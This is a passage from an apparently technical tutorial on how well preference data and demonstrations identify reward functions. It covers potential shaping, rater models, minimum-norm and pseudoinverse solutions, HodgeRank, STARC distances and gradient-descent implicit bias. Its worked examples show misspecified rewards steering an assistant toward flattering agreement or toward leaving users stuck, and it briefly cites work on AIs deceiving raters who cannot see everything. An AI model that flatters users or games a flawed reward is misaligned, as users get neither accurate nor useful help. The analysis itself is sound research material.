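Starting from "stuck", solving the problem at once and leaving it solved has a return of 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 under the original reward and 2 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 1 under the shaped one. Starting from "solved", leaving the problem solved returns 2 under the original reward and −2 under the shaped one. Undoing the solution and then waiting forever returns 0 under the original reward and −4 under the shaped one, so the difference between these two choices is 2 under both rewards.

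The two rewards lead to the same behaviour here, but they would suggest different values to someone reading the table. The original reward favours the user having a solution, while the shaped reward favours providing one and penalizes every later step in which the problem remains solved.

### What trajectories and demonstrations reveal

Skalse and colleagues prove how much of this ambiguity remains for different kinds of data, assuming unlimited samples and known dynamics. If raters compare complete trajectories and follow the Bradley–Terry model on returns, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for steps that no trajectory from a starting state can reach. The potential must be the same at every possible starting state, since comparisons of trajectories with different starts would reveal any difference there. In the example, if every trajectory starts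 with the user stuck, comparisons of complete trajectories can't distinguish the two columns of the table.

Comparing short fragments gives much more information. If raters compare every pair of possible fragments, including fragments of different lengths, their choice rates determine the reward of every step exactly. For example, under the original reward, raters would be indifferent between a step that solves the problem and a step of waiting, but under the shaped reward they would favour the solution about 88% of the time. Determining every reward exactly requires raters to compare a single step with an empty fragment, which real raters seldom do.

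Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. If we observe an agent that always acts optimally, we learn which actions are best in each state but not by how much. We could make the reward of an inferior action far lower without changing what the agent does. If the data contain only the agent's trajectories, the rewards in states it never visits are even less constrained. They can take any values that don't give the agent a reason to go there.

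An agent that acts with some randomness reveals more about its reward, because it chooses better actions more often. In the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value and λ measures the randomness. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to long-run values. Skalse and colleagues show that such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution across next states. Redistribution changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

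*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping can't be detected from choices in this model. Subtracting Φ(s) from the long-run value of every action in state s leaves the differences between those values unchanged, so the choice probabilities don't change either. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving the converse, that shaping is the only ambiguity when rewards depend just on the state and action. Prompt constants are a special case in which the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and γ = 0 because nothing later counts.

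A linear reward can have these ambiguities only if its features can express them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies linear rewards learned from demonstrations and measures the parameter error in a norm based on the curvature of the training loss. This curvature also shows which directions the demonstrations identify. A direction in which the loss is flat adds nothing to the error, just as null directions add nothing to the error that Zhu and colleagues bound.

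### A second environment or discount rate

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write down every reward that could explain the policy π of an agent with this kind of randomness. For any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy, where E is the average over next states. The function v is the agent's long-run value in each state, and the policy gives no information about it. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk entries, the policy reveals n(k − 1) of them, and n are left open. In the two-state example, four rewards generate two observable probabilities.

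Observing a second agent can help if it has the same reward but a different discount rate or different dynamics. Suppose two rewards f and f′ are both consistent with both agents. Their difference must then be a shaping term for each agent:

f′ − f = w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ̃Ẽ[u(s′)],

where γ̃ and Ẽ refer to the second agent. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces w or u to be constant. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to adding a constant, provided some reward explains both. The constant has no effect on behaviour in their setting, where the process never ends.

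We can check the condition in the two-state example, where each action leads to a definite next state. The first agent has γ = 0.5 and the second has γ = 0.9. Fixing the next state and varying the current one shows that the difference in w between "stuck" and "solved" must equal the difference in u. Fixing the current state and varying the next shows that 0.5 times the difference in w must equal 0.9 times the difference in u. Both equations hold only if the differences are zero, so these two discount rates are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

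The more patient agent helps because it would act differently under the two rewards in the table. With γ = 0.9, solving the problem at once and leaving it solved returns 9 under the original reward but 2 − 9 = −7 under the shaped one, while waiting forever returns 0 under both. An agent with the shaped reward would therefore tend to leave the user stuck. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 would also satisfy the condition, but then small errors in the estimated policies could cause large errors in the reward, so Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the linear system. This is the same problem as weak identification in ordinary comparisons.

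Restrictions on the reward can sometimes replace the second agent. Kang notes that if the reward depends only on the state, one policy determines it up to a constant exactly when every non-constant potential would make the reward depend on the action. This holds in the two-state example, because the two actions in each state lead to different next states. Without such a restriction, a sophisticated algorithm doesn't remove the ambiguity. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the system's own, and is designed to separate the reward from the potential. According to Kang, even its ideal solution identifies only log π(a|s). Recovering a reward from that requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, a sufficiently connected set of transitions, and training that reaches the exact optimum.

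### How the model of the rater changes the answer

All the results about comparisons so far assume that raters judge a fragment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues propose that raters respond to regret instead. The regret of a step is the value of acting optimally from the current state minus the value of taking the chosen action and acting optimally afterwards. A fragment's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps, which is zero if every action is optimal and positive otherwise.

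The counterexample has a single decision. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky action gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5, so it is optimal. If a win gives only 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and the safe one is optimal. Raters who always choose the higher partial return rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases, so their choices can't determine which action is optimal.

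Raters who respond to regret give different answers in the two cases. If winning pays 11, they rate the win and the loss equally, because both follow from the optimal action, and prefer either to the safe payment. If winning pays 9, they prefer the safe payment. In general, these raters rank a fragment highest exactly when it has zero regret, so unlimited comparisons of all fragments of a given length determine which policies are optimal. They may not determine the reward itself, because perfectly consistent raters can make identical choices whether a win pays 11 or 12.

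The choices of inconsistent raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model on partial returns could in principle distinguish a win that pays 11 from one that pays 9. These raters would choose the safe payment over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win pays 11, and about once in 8,000 if it pays 9. The reward is identified, but learning it from these choices would take a very large number of labels. More generally, Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but that perfectly consistent comparisons of outcomes are an exception when the outcomes are partly random.

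Knox and colleagues also show a problem with partial return that arises even when preferences aren't perfectly consistent. If both fragments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally. But if a task ends when the system reaches a goal, this constant can reverse the best behaviour. A reward of −1 per step makes the system hurry to the goal, while +1 per step makes it avoid the goal forever. Skalse and colleagues' result for fragments avoids this problem only because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths. Regret depends on the constant, because the constant changes which actions are optimal.

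These arguments show which kind of rater would be more informative, but not how people choose. To study that, Knox and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare short fragments of a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that better matched human preferences. But the task was simple, and regret requires raters to recognise good decisions, which is harder in areas they don't know well. A developer can detect some failures of the regret model. In the gambling example, someone who prefers the win to the loss can't be responding to regret as defined here, because both outcomes follow from the same action.

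The two models are equivalent when raters compare single answers to the same prompt. If an answer ends the interaction, its regret is the reward of the best possible answer minus its own reward. The best possible reward is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the regret model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model used in the running example. The choice of model matters when raters compare parts of a longer conversation.

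Raters may also be unable to see everything that matters. If the raters in the running example can't check accuracy and believe that every response is equally likely to be accurate, they will choose at random between the two responses in an accuracy pair. A developer who mistakenly assumes that they can see accuracy would conclude that its weight is 0, even though these choices are consistent with any weight.

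Raters' beliefs can also mix the value of one attribute into the estimated weights of others. If these raters instead think that polite, agreeing responses are accurate 70% of the time and blunt, disagreeing ones 50% of the time, the second row of D becomes (0.2, 1, 1). The reward difference they perceive is 0.2 × 2 + 1 = 1.4, so about 80% choose the polite, agreeing response. Someone who ignored their beliefs would estimate the sum of the politeness and agreement weights as 1.4 instead of 1, because the estimate would include the 0.4 that comes from the value raters place on accuracy.

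*When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang and colleagues, characterises this ambiguity for behaviour over time. Even if a developer knows exactly what raters believe after each observation, the raters' choices determine only the average return under those beliefs, up to a constant. A change to the returns that averages to zero under those beliefs after every possible observation therefore has no effect on the choices. In some environments no reward function can produce such a change, because the reward for one event contributes to the returns of many trajectories. Modelling the raters' beliefs correctly is enough to recover the returns up to a constant in those environments, but the ambiguity remains in others.

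### Which quantities survive

A quantity is safe to use if it stays the same under every change to the reward that the preference data can't detect. The difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt doesn't depend on the prompt constant, so we can use a reward model to choose the best of several answers without determining that constant. The difference must still pass the row-space test, which the difference between polite disagreement and blunt agreement fails.

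If two language models answer the same prompts, the per-prompt constants shift both average rewards equally and cancel in the difference. They don't cancel if one model answers coding questions and the other gives personal advice, so comparing their average rewards doesn't show which model is better.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves the corresponding result for behaviour over time. If an agent acts with the kind of randomness described above, we can compare policies using log π(a|s) in place of its reward, with λ set to 1. The true reward differs from this substitute only by potential shaping, which changes the value of every policy by the same amount. In the one-step case, if an agent chooses A 88% of the time and B 12% of the time, the substitute rewards differ by log 0.88 − log 0.12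 ≈ 2, the same difference we obtained by inverting the logistic function.

Their result covers unobserved policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. For example, if a platform removes an option, the data determine how much better or worse off the agent would be after adjusting its behaviour. An earlier treatment, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), shows that the data identify the differences from almost every starting state as well as on average. The exact reward is needed only for purposes such as interpreting its individual features or predicting behaviour under other dynamics or discount rates.

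Absolute reward thresholds generally fail. Suppose a system shows an answer only if its reward exceeds 1. An accurate, blunt disagreement about the business plan has a reward of 2 if the fourth feature has a weight of 0, but −3 if the weight is −5, and the data fit both weights. Comparing rewards across prompts to find the ones a system answers worst has the same problem. A developer could instead set a threshold on how much an answer's reward exceeds that of a reference answer to the same prompt, such as a standard refusal. The prompt constant cancels in this margin, but the comparisons must still determine the difference in reward between the two answers.

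Transfer to new dynamics can fail even more badly. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, with a reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure. Its average reward is 0, and swapping the two rewards would leave it at 0. In an environment where the action succeeds 90% of the time, the original rewards average 8 and the swapped ones −8. Skalse and colleagues consider data sources that can't detect when reward is redistributed across next states without changing the average. They prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the original data can have any average under the new probabilities. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state.

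Rewards that depend only on the state and action can still mislead in new dynamics, because shaping then builds the old transition probabilities into the reward for each action. In the two-state example, the shaped reward would be 2 for every attempt at a solution, whether or not it works. Suppose that in a new environment attempts always fail, but waiting lets the user solve the problem without help. With γ still 0.5, the original reward gives a return of 1 for waiting and then leaving the solution alone, and 0 for attempting forever. The shaped reward gives −1 for waiting and 4 for attempting, so the assistant would keep making useless attempts.

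## What the minimum-norm solution recovers and what it sets to zero

A developer who needs one reward has to choose a member of the family that fits, and a common choice is the smallest by the L2 norm. In the running example, the squared length of (2, t, 1 − t) is

4 + t² + (1 − t)²,

which is smallest at t = ½. The minimum-norm solution is therefore (2, 0.5, 0.5). It divides the value of 1 evenly between politeness and agreement, while the true parameters are (2, 1.2, −0.2).

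### The pseudoinverse

Let z be the list of reward differences that unlimited labels reveal, so that a reward fits when Dθ = z. In the example, z = (2, 1). Any θ splits into a part θ_R in the row space and a perpendicular part θ_N made of null directions. Two rewards that fit differ only by a null direction, so they have the same θ_R. By Pythagoras,

|θ|² = |θ_R|² + |θ_N|².

The first term is the same for every reward that fits, so the one with the smallest norm has θ_N = 0. Only one reward that fits has θ_N = 0, and we call it θ†.

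Because θ† lies in the row space, it equals Dᵀw for some list of weights w, one for each compared pair. Substituting this into Dθ = z gives DDᵀw = z. If no row of D is a weighted sum of the other rows, we can invert DDᵀ and get

θ† = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹z.

In the example, DDᵀ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2. The weights are w = (2, ½), and θ† = 2·(1, 0, 0) + ½·(0, 1, 1) = (2, 0.5, 0.5).

Real datasets usually have redundant rows, so DDᵀ has no inverse. The singular value decomposition D = USVᵀ gives a formula that always works:

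θ† = D⁺z = Σ (uᵢ·z / sᵢ) vᵢ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are columns of U and V, and the sum runs over the nonzero singular values sᵢ. The matrix D⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the same operation that turned the Fisher information into a variance.

With finitely many labels, often no θ fits all the estimated differences in z. D⁺z is then the shortest θ among those with the smallest sum of squared errors. This differs slightly from the maximum-likelihood estimate, which gives more weight to pairs with more labels. D⁺z also can't be computed if raters are unanimous about a pair, because the estimated log-odds are infinite. A developer can instead take any finite maximum-likelihood estimate and multiply it by D⁺D, which removes the null part and leaves the fit unchanged.

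### A projection of the true parameters

Since z = Dθ for the true θ, the solution is θ† = D⁺Dθ. The matrix D⁺D projects θ onto the row space of D. In the example, it keeps the accuracy weight and replaces each of the other two weights with their average, (1.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

For any linear functional, it follows that

c·θ† = c·θ − c_N·θ_N,

where c_N is the null part of c. If c_N is zero, the functional is identified and θ† gives its exact value. Otherwise θ† leaves out the contribution of the null directions. The true parameters have θ_N = (0, 0.7, −0.7), which produces the errors in this table.

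| Quantity | Truth | Minimum-norm solution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness plus agreement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accurate disagreement minus inaccurate agreement, both blunt | 2.2 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Politeness alone | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Agreement alone | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Politeness minus agreement | 1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |

The minimum-norm solution sets the null part to zero, but the undetermined weights can still be nonzero. The weight on agreement comes out positive, although the raters slightly penalize agreement. When two replies are blunt and equally accurate but only one agrees with the user, the minimum-norm solution predicts that about 62% of raters will choose the agreeing reply, while the true figure is about 45%. Reinforcement learning on this reward would encourage flattery only because agreement always accompanied politeness in the data.

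Each new independent comparison brings θ† closer to the true θ or leaves the distance unchanged, because θ† becomes the projection of θ onto a larger space. But the estimate of a particular quantity can still get worse. With only the accuracy pairs, the solution would be (2, 0, 0), and its agreement weight would be off by 0.2. Adding the pairs that differ in both politeness and agreement reduces the distance to θ from about 1.22 to 0.99 but increases the error in the agreement weight to 0.7.

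### Ridge regression and small singular values

Ridge regression leads to the same solution. It minimises

|Dθ − z|² + λ|θ|²,

where the penalty λ is a positive number that determines how much a large θ costs. With exact labels, the answer is

θ_λ = Σ [sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ)] (vᵢ·θ) vᵢ.

The fraction in brackets approaches 1 as λ shrinks, so θ_λ approaches θ†. In the example, λ = 1 gives (1, 0.33, 0.33), λ = 0.1 gives (1.82, 0.48, 0.48) and λ = 0.01 gives (1.98, 0.50, 0.50). The contrast between politeness and agreement is 0 at every positive λ. At λ = 0, every member of the family (2, t, 1 − t) minimises the expression, so the penalty alone determines t, however small λ is.

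Reward models usually minimise a logistic loss instead of squared error, but the limit is the same if some finite θ minimises the loss. The penalised loss of θ_λ is no higher than that of θ†, and θ† has the lowest possible unpenalised loss, so |θ_λ| is at most |θ†|. As λ shrinks, the unpenalised loss of θ_λ approaches its minimum. The limit must then minimise that loss with a norm no larger than |θ†|, and only θ† does so. The argument fails if raters are perfectly consistent, because the loss then keeps falling as θ grows.

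Noise causes a separate problem. An error e in z along uᵢ moves the solution by e/sᵢ along vᵢ, so a small error becomes large when sᵢ is small. Suppose a grader scores agreement on a continuous scale, and the dataset gains a third kind of pair that differs by (0, 1, 0.9). The true reward difference for this pair is 1.2 − 0.18 = 1.02. The data now determine all three weights, so exact labels would give the true θ. But the smallest singular value is about 0.05, so an error along the corresponding uᵢ grows about twentyfold.

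With 2,000 labels on the new pair, the estimated difference is typically off by about 0.05. An estimate of 0.97 instead of 1.02 changes the politeness weight to 0.7 and the agreement weight to 0.3, which lowers the contrast from 1.4 to 0.4. An estimate of 1.07 raises the contrast to 2.4.

A developer can reduce this noise by treating every singular value below some cutoff as zero, or by using ridge regression. A cutoff of 0.1 gives a stable contrast of about 0.03, and ridge regression with λ = 0.01 gives about 0.31. Both estimates are far from the true 1.4 because both methods reduce noise by pulling the contrast towards 0. This may be worthwhile when labels are scarce, but it brings back the even split that the third kind of pair could have corrected.

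The default cutoffs in standard software don't solve the problem, since they only guard against rounding errors. For a matrix with 15,000 rows and 23 columns, the size Sharma and colleagues used, MATLAB's default would be about 3 × 10⁻¹² times the largest singular value. A direction's singular value can easily exceed this cutoff even when the direction is too noisy to use.

The pseudoinverse can also change abruptly when D changes slightly. If we replace the 0.9 in the third pair with 0.99 or 0.999, exact labels still give a contrast of 1.4. At exactly 1, the contrast drops to 0.

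### The smallest worst-case error

The best argument for θ† is that it minimises the worst possible error. Suppose we know that the true θ has norm at most B. Every reward that fits has the form θ† + v, where v is a null direction, and the bound requires |v|² ≤ B² − |θ†|². The possible values of c·θ therefore fill the interval

c·θ† ± |c_N| √(B² − |θ†|²).

The midpoint, c·θ†, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, so θ† is the best choice by this standard for every functional at once. We can compute θ† without knowing B, which we need only to calculate how large the error could be.

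In the example, |θ†|² is 4.5, so with B = 3, √(B² − |θ†|²) is about 2.12. Multiplying this by √2, the length of the null part of the contrast (0, 1, −1), gives the earlier range from −3 to 3. Under this bound, a blunt, accurate disagreement scores at least as high as a blunt, inaccurate agreement, with a gap between 0 and 3. The bound does not determine whether polite disagreement scores higher than blunt agreement.

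The data give only a lower bound on the true norm, |θ†|, so the upper bound B has to come from another source. The guarantee also depends on measuring size by L2 distance from zero. A different norm or reference point can give a different midpoint.

Minimising the worst-case error also doesn't make θ† a likely value of θ. Suppose we knew that the true norm was √5.48, or about 2.34. The only rewards that fit the data and have this norm are the true one, (2, 1.2, −0.2), and its mirror image, (2, −0.2, 1.2), so the contrast would have to be 1.4 or −1.4. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error would still be 0, even though we'd know that 0 was wrong.

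### Why a zero is not a finding

The minimum-norm solution would be (2, 0.5, 0.5) even if the true parameters were (2, 50, −49), because the comparisons would give the same z. The equal weights are therefore not evidence that raters value politeness and agreement equally. A reader might still draw that conclusion, and the standard error of 0 for this contrast would make it look like a precise estimate.

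The amount that θ† leaves out can be large when the reward has many features. Suppose that θ has d entries and points in a random direction, and that D has rank k, meaning that its row space has k dimensions. Choose perpendicular axes so that the first k span the row space. By symmetry, each axis has an expected share 1/d of the squared length of θ. The solution keeps the components along the first k axes, so the expected share that it recovers is

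k/d.

With 1,000 independent comparisons and 4,096 features, the minimum-norm solution recovers on average about 24% of the squared length of the true θ. The standard deviation is only about 1 percentage point because there are so many dimensions. The solution is about half as long as the true θ, and the angle between them is about 60 degrees.

If the feature difference of a new pair also points in a random direction, the solution correctly predicts which response has the higher reward about 66% of the time. Doubling the number of independent comparisons to 2,000 raises this to about 75%. Both figures are better than chance (50%), so the solution is useful, but its weights mostly reflect which comparisons the developer happened to collect.

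The assumption of random directions is probably too pessimistic for actual reward models. New responses often differ in the same ways as the training responses, and the features that matter most to people may also vary most in the data. In the running example, θ† recovers 4.5/5.48, or about 82%, of the squared length, more than the two thirds expected for a random direction, because accuracy has the largest weight and the data determine it exactly. But the comparisons contain no evidence about the null directions, so a developer can't tell from them alone whether a dataset is this favourable.

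### Rankings that join separate groups

The same convention can rank one item above another without any evidence. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, a method that uses comparisons to give each item a score. Each compared pair has a measured margin, such as the log-odds of choosing one item over the other. HodgeRank chooses the scores whose differences best fit these margins, by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors. Pairs that nobody compared have a weight of zero.

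The comparisons don't determine a constant shared by all the scores, so the method needs a rule to choose among equally good solutions. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies HodgeRank to language models, uses the pseudoinverse to find the minimum-norm solution. *Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation* (2024) writes this solution in terms of the graph Laplacian, which is DᵀD when every comparison has equal weight. It adds up each item's margins, counting losses as negative, and multiplies the list of totals by the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian. In that paper's setting, raters compare every item with every other, so the pseudoinverse fixes only one shared constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

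The choice does affect the ranking when the comparisons form separate groups. In the earlier case of four drafts that raters compared only in two separate pairs, suppose that draft 1 beats draft 2 by 2 and draft 3 beats draft 4 by 4. The total margins are (2, −2, 4, −4), and the minimum-norm scores are

(1, −1, 2, −2).

Draft 3 therefore ranks above draft 1, although adding 10 to the scores of drafts 1 and 2 would fit the comparisons equally well. The minimum-norm solution is perpendicular to the vectors that add a constant to every score in one group, so its scores sum to zero within each group. Using it amounts to assuming that both groups are equally good on average. This might be reasonable if the same person wrote all four drafts, but not if an expert wrote the first two and a beginner wrote the others.

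The order of drafts 1 and 3 can change without any new information about how they compare. Suppose raters find that three more drafts tie with draft 3. The second group now has four equally good drafts and one that is worse by 4. For the group's scores to sum to zero, draft 3 must fall from 2 to 0.8, below draft 1. One comparison across the groups would settle the order. For example, if draft 1 beat draft 4 by 5, it would be 1 better than draft 3.

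Jiang and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by how far the fitted score differences are from the measured margins, which they call a "certificate of reliability". Large errors show that the preferences are cyclic. For example, if draft 1 beats draft 2, draft 2 beats draft 3, and draft 3 beats draft 1, each by a margin of 1, then all three fitted scores are 0 and every fitted difference is off by 1. These errors correctly indicate that no meaningful ranking exists.

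However, the certificate can't detect missing comparisons. The scores (1, −1, 2, −2) match both measured margins exactly, so the ranking of the four drafts passes. A developer should therefore also check whether the comparison graph is connected. Missing data don't always disconnect it. In a Netflix dataset cited in the paper, 99% of the possible film ratings were missing, but films can still be linked through viewers who rated several of them.

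### Choosing one reward from an equivalence class

Choosing the smallest reward is easier to justify when all the candidates lead to the same decisions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) chooses among such candidates this way to measure how much two reward functions differ. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because potential shaping can make it large without changing how the rewards rank policies. In the earlier example of an assistant that solves a user's problem, the L2 distance between the original and shaped rewards is about 4.9.

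To compare two rewards, STARC first replaces each with a standard representative of its equivalence class, the set of rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution across next states. The function that chooses the representative is called a canonicalisation function and must be linear. STARC then divides each representative by its norm, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies either. Finally, it measures the distance between the two normalised rewards.

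A canonicalisation function is minimal if it always chooses a reward with the smallest norm in its class. For an L2 norm, this means projecting the reward onto the directions perpendicular to every change that shaping and redistribution can make. The same projection gives θ† when the null directions of D take the place of these changes.

The assistant example shows the result for its four possible steps, with γ = 0.5.

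| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Smallest equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck to stuck | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Stuck to solved | 0 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Solved to solved | 1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Solved to stuck | 0 | −4 | −0.4 |

Both rewards have the same representative, so the STARC distance between them is 0. The representative has a norm of about 0.84, compared with 1 for the original reward and 4.6 for the shaped one. It also preserves differences in return between trajectories that start in the same state. Starting from "stuck", solving the problem at once and leaving it solved has a return of 0.6, while waiting forever has a return of −0.4, a difference of 1, as under the original reward.

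Skalse and colleagues prove that each class has exactly one minimal reward under any weighted L2 norm. If two different rewards in a class shared the smallest norm, the reward halfway between them would also be in the class and have a smaller norm, a contradiction. This argument fails for the largest-entry norm, which measures a reward by its largest absolute value. In the family (2, t, 1 − t), every t from −1 to 2 gives a norm of 2, so the contrast between politeness and agreement can be anything from −3 to 3. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that minimal canonicalisation isn't unique for this norm. They use the minimal L2 version as their standard because it simplifies proofs.

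The STARC distance is useful because it limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the true reward R₁, and suppose that a learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The regret from switching from π₁ to π₂ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret relative to the range of possible returns. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form on the worst regret, so a large distance means that some switch does real damage.

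These bounds hold for every valid canonicalisation function, but the authors state that minimal ones make them tighter. This may be because one step of their proof bounds the regret by the product of a constant, the norm of the canonicalised true reward, and the distance d, and the minimal choice makes that norm as small as possible. But d also depends on the choice of representative, so the smaller norm alone doesn't show how much the bound improves.

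Their experiments don't settle the question either. They tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance using the L2 norm had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure that removes shaping but not redistribution. However, this STARC distance chose its representatives using the values of a fixed policy rather than by smallest norm, and the minimum-norm version they tested removed only shaping. The results therefore support removing both shaping and redistribution, but not choosing the smallest reward in particular.

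The equivalence class depends on the environment. For example, the two assistant rewards belong to the same class at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.9. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be evaluated. Under those dynamics, replacing a reward with the smallest member of its class can't change which policy is best.

Projecting away the null directions of preference data offers no such protection. It would map both (2, 1.2, −0.2) and (2, 0, 1) to (2, 0.5, 0.5), although the first favours polite disagreement with the user's business plan and the second favours blunt agreement.

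## How training settles on one solution

Developers usually find a reward by starting from some θ and improving it in small steps, rather than by computing it with a pseudoinverse. The final θ depends on the starting θ. In the running example, two training runs on identical data can end at (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which rank polite disagreement and blunt agreement in opposite orders.

### Why gradient descent never leaves the row space

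Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. For a pair with feature difference δ and choice rate P, the logistic loss is

−P log σ(δ·θ) − (1 − P) log σ(−δ·θ).

Its gradient is (σ(δ·θ) − P)δ. The bracket is a single number, the error in the predicted choice rate, so each pair contributes a multiple of its own feature difference. The gradient for the whole dataset is

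e₁δ₁ + e₂δ₂ + … + e_mδ_m,

where eᵢ is the error on pair i. The squared loss ½(δ·θ − z)² gives the same expression with e = δ·θ − z. A null direction v is perpendicular to every δ, so it is perpendicular to every step, and v·θ keeps its starting value throughout training.

If training uses the squared loss with a step size of 0.25 and starts at (0, 0, 3), the first step leads to (0.5, −0.5, 2.5), because the accuracy pair has an error of −2 and the other pair an error of 2. The politeness and agreement weights both fall by 0.5, and they always change by the same amount because their entries are equal in every row of D. The agreement weight therefore stays 3 above the politeness weight, and training converges to (2, −1, 2), the only reward that fits the data and has that difference.

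| Start | End | Politeness minus agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | −1 |
| (0, 0, 3) | (2, −1, 2) | −3 |

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state the general result that if gradient descent on a squared loss reaches a solution that fits the data, it reaches the one closest to its starting point in L2 distance. Neither random batches nor the step size changes this. The logistic loss leads to the same endpoints when the choice rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a finite θ then reproduces them exactly.

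Gradient descent thus finds the minimum-norm solution when it starts at zero. Developers often give a new last layer small random weights instead. In the earlier case of 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, training leaves the random weights unchanged in every null direction, and two runs with different random starts will disagree on almost every new pair. How much they disagree depends on the size of the initial weights, so starting the layer at exactly zero removes this source of variation.

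### When the model can fit every label

In most preference datasets each pair has a single label, so the observed choice rate is 0 or 1. If no row of D is a weighted sum of the others, then whatever the labels are, some θ matches all of them, including any mistaken ones. This is usually the case when the last layer has more features than there are pairs. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because doubling a θ that matches every label always lowers the loss.

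Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead. The length of θ grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution. Orient each δ so that the preferred response comes first. The L2 maximum-margin solution is the shortest θ that satisfies

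δ·θ ≥ 1 for every pair.

A pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its reward difference grows. Late in training, almost all of the remaining gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest differences, called support vectors, and θ becomes a sum of these vectors with positive weights.

Suppose the raters in the running example are unanimous on both kinds of pair. The constraints are that the accuracy weight is at least 1 and that the other two weights add up to at least 1. The shortest solution is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which again splits the value evenly between politeness and agreement. The margin condition treats both kinds of pair alike, so accuracy gets the same value as politeness and agreement together, although the true values are 2 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the maximum margin as the counterpart of the minimum norm in regression, for labels that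 a model can fit perfectly.

Soudry and colleagues emphasise that the limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting point, but the starting point still matters along the null direction. The table follows a run from (0, 0, 1) with very small steps. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | θ | θ divided by its accuracy weight | Politeness minus agreement |
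|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.18, 1.01, 2.01) | (1, 0.47, 0.93) | −1 |
| 1,000 | (6.90, 3.30, 4.30) | (1, 0.48, 0.62) | −1 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 6.75, 7.75) | (1, 0.49, 0.56) | −1 |

The direction approaches (1, 0.5, 0.5), but the reward for blunt agreement always stays 1 higher than the reward for polite disagreement, so a system that picks the higher-scoring reply will always agree bluntly. The limiting direction determines which of two replies scores higher only if the maximum-margin solution gives them different rewards. Otherwise, the starting point determines the ranking.

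The table also shows how slowly the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, while the direction typically approaches its limit only as 1/log t. In the example, the loss has fallen to about 0.0015 by time 1,000, but the agreement weight is still 30% larger than the politeness weight.

### Other optimisers

The L2 norm appears in these results because gradient descent measures step size by ordinary distance. Other methods use different measures. Exponentiated gradient descent, for example, multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it, which keeps all weights positive. It belongs to a family called mirror descent. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent also ends at the solution that fits the data and is closest to the start, by the method's own measure of distance.

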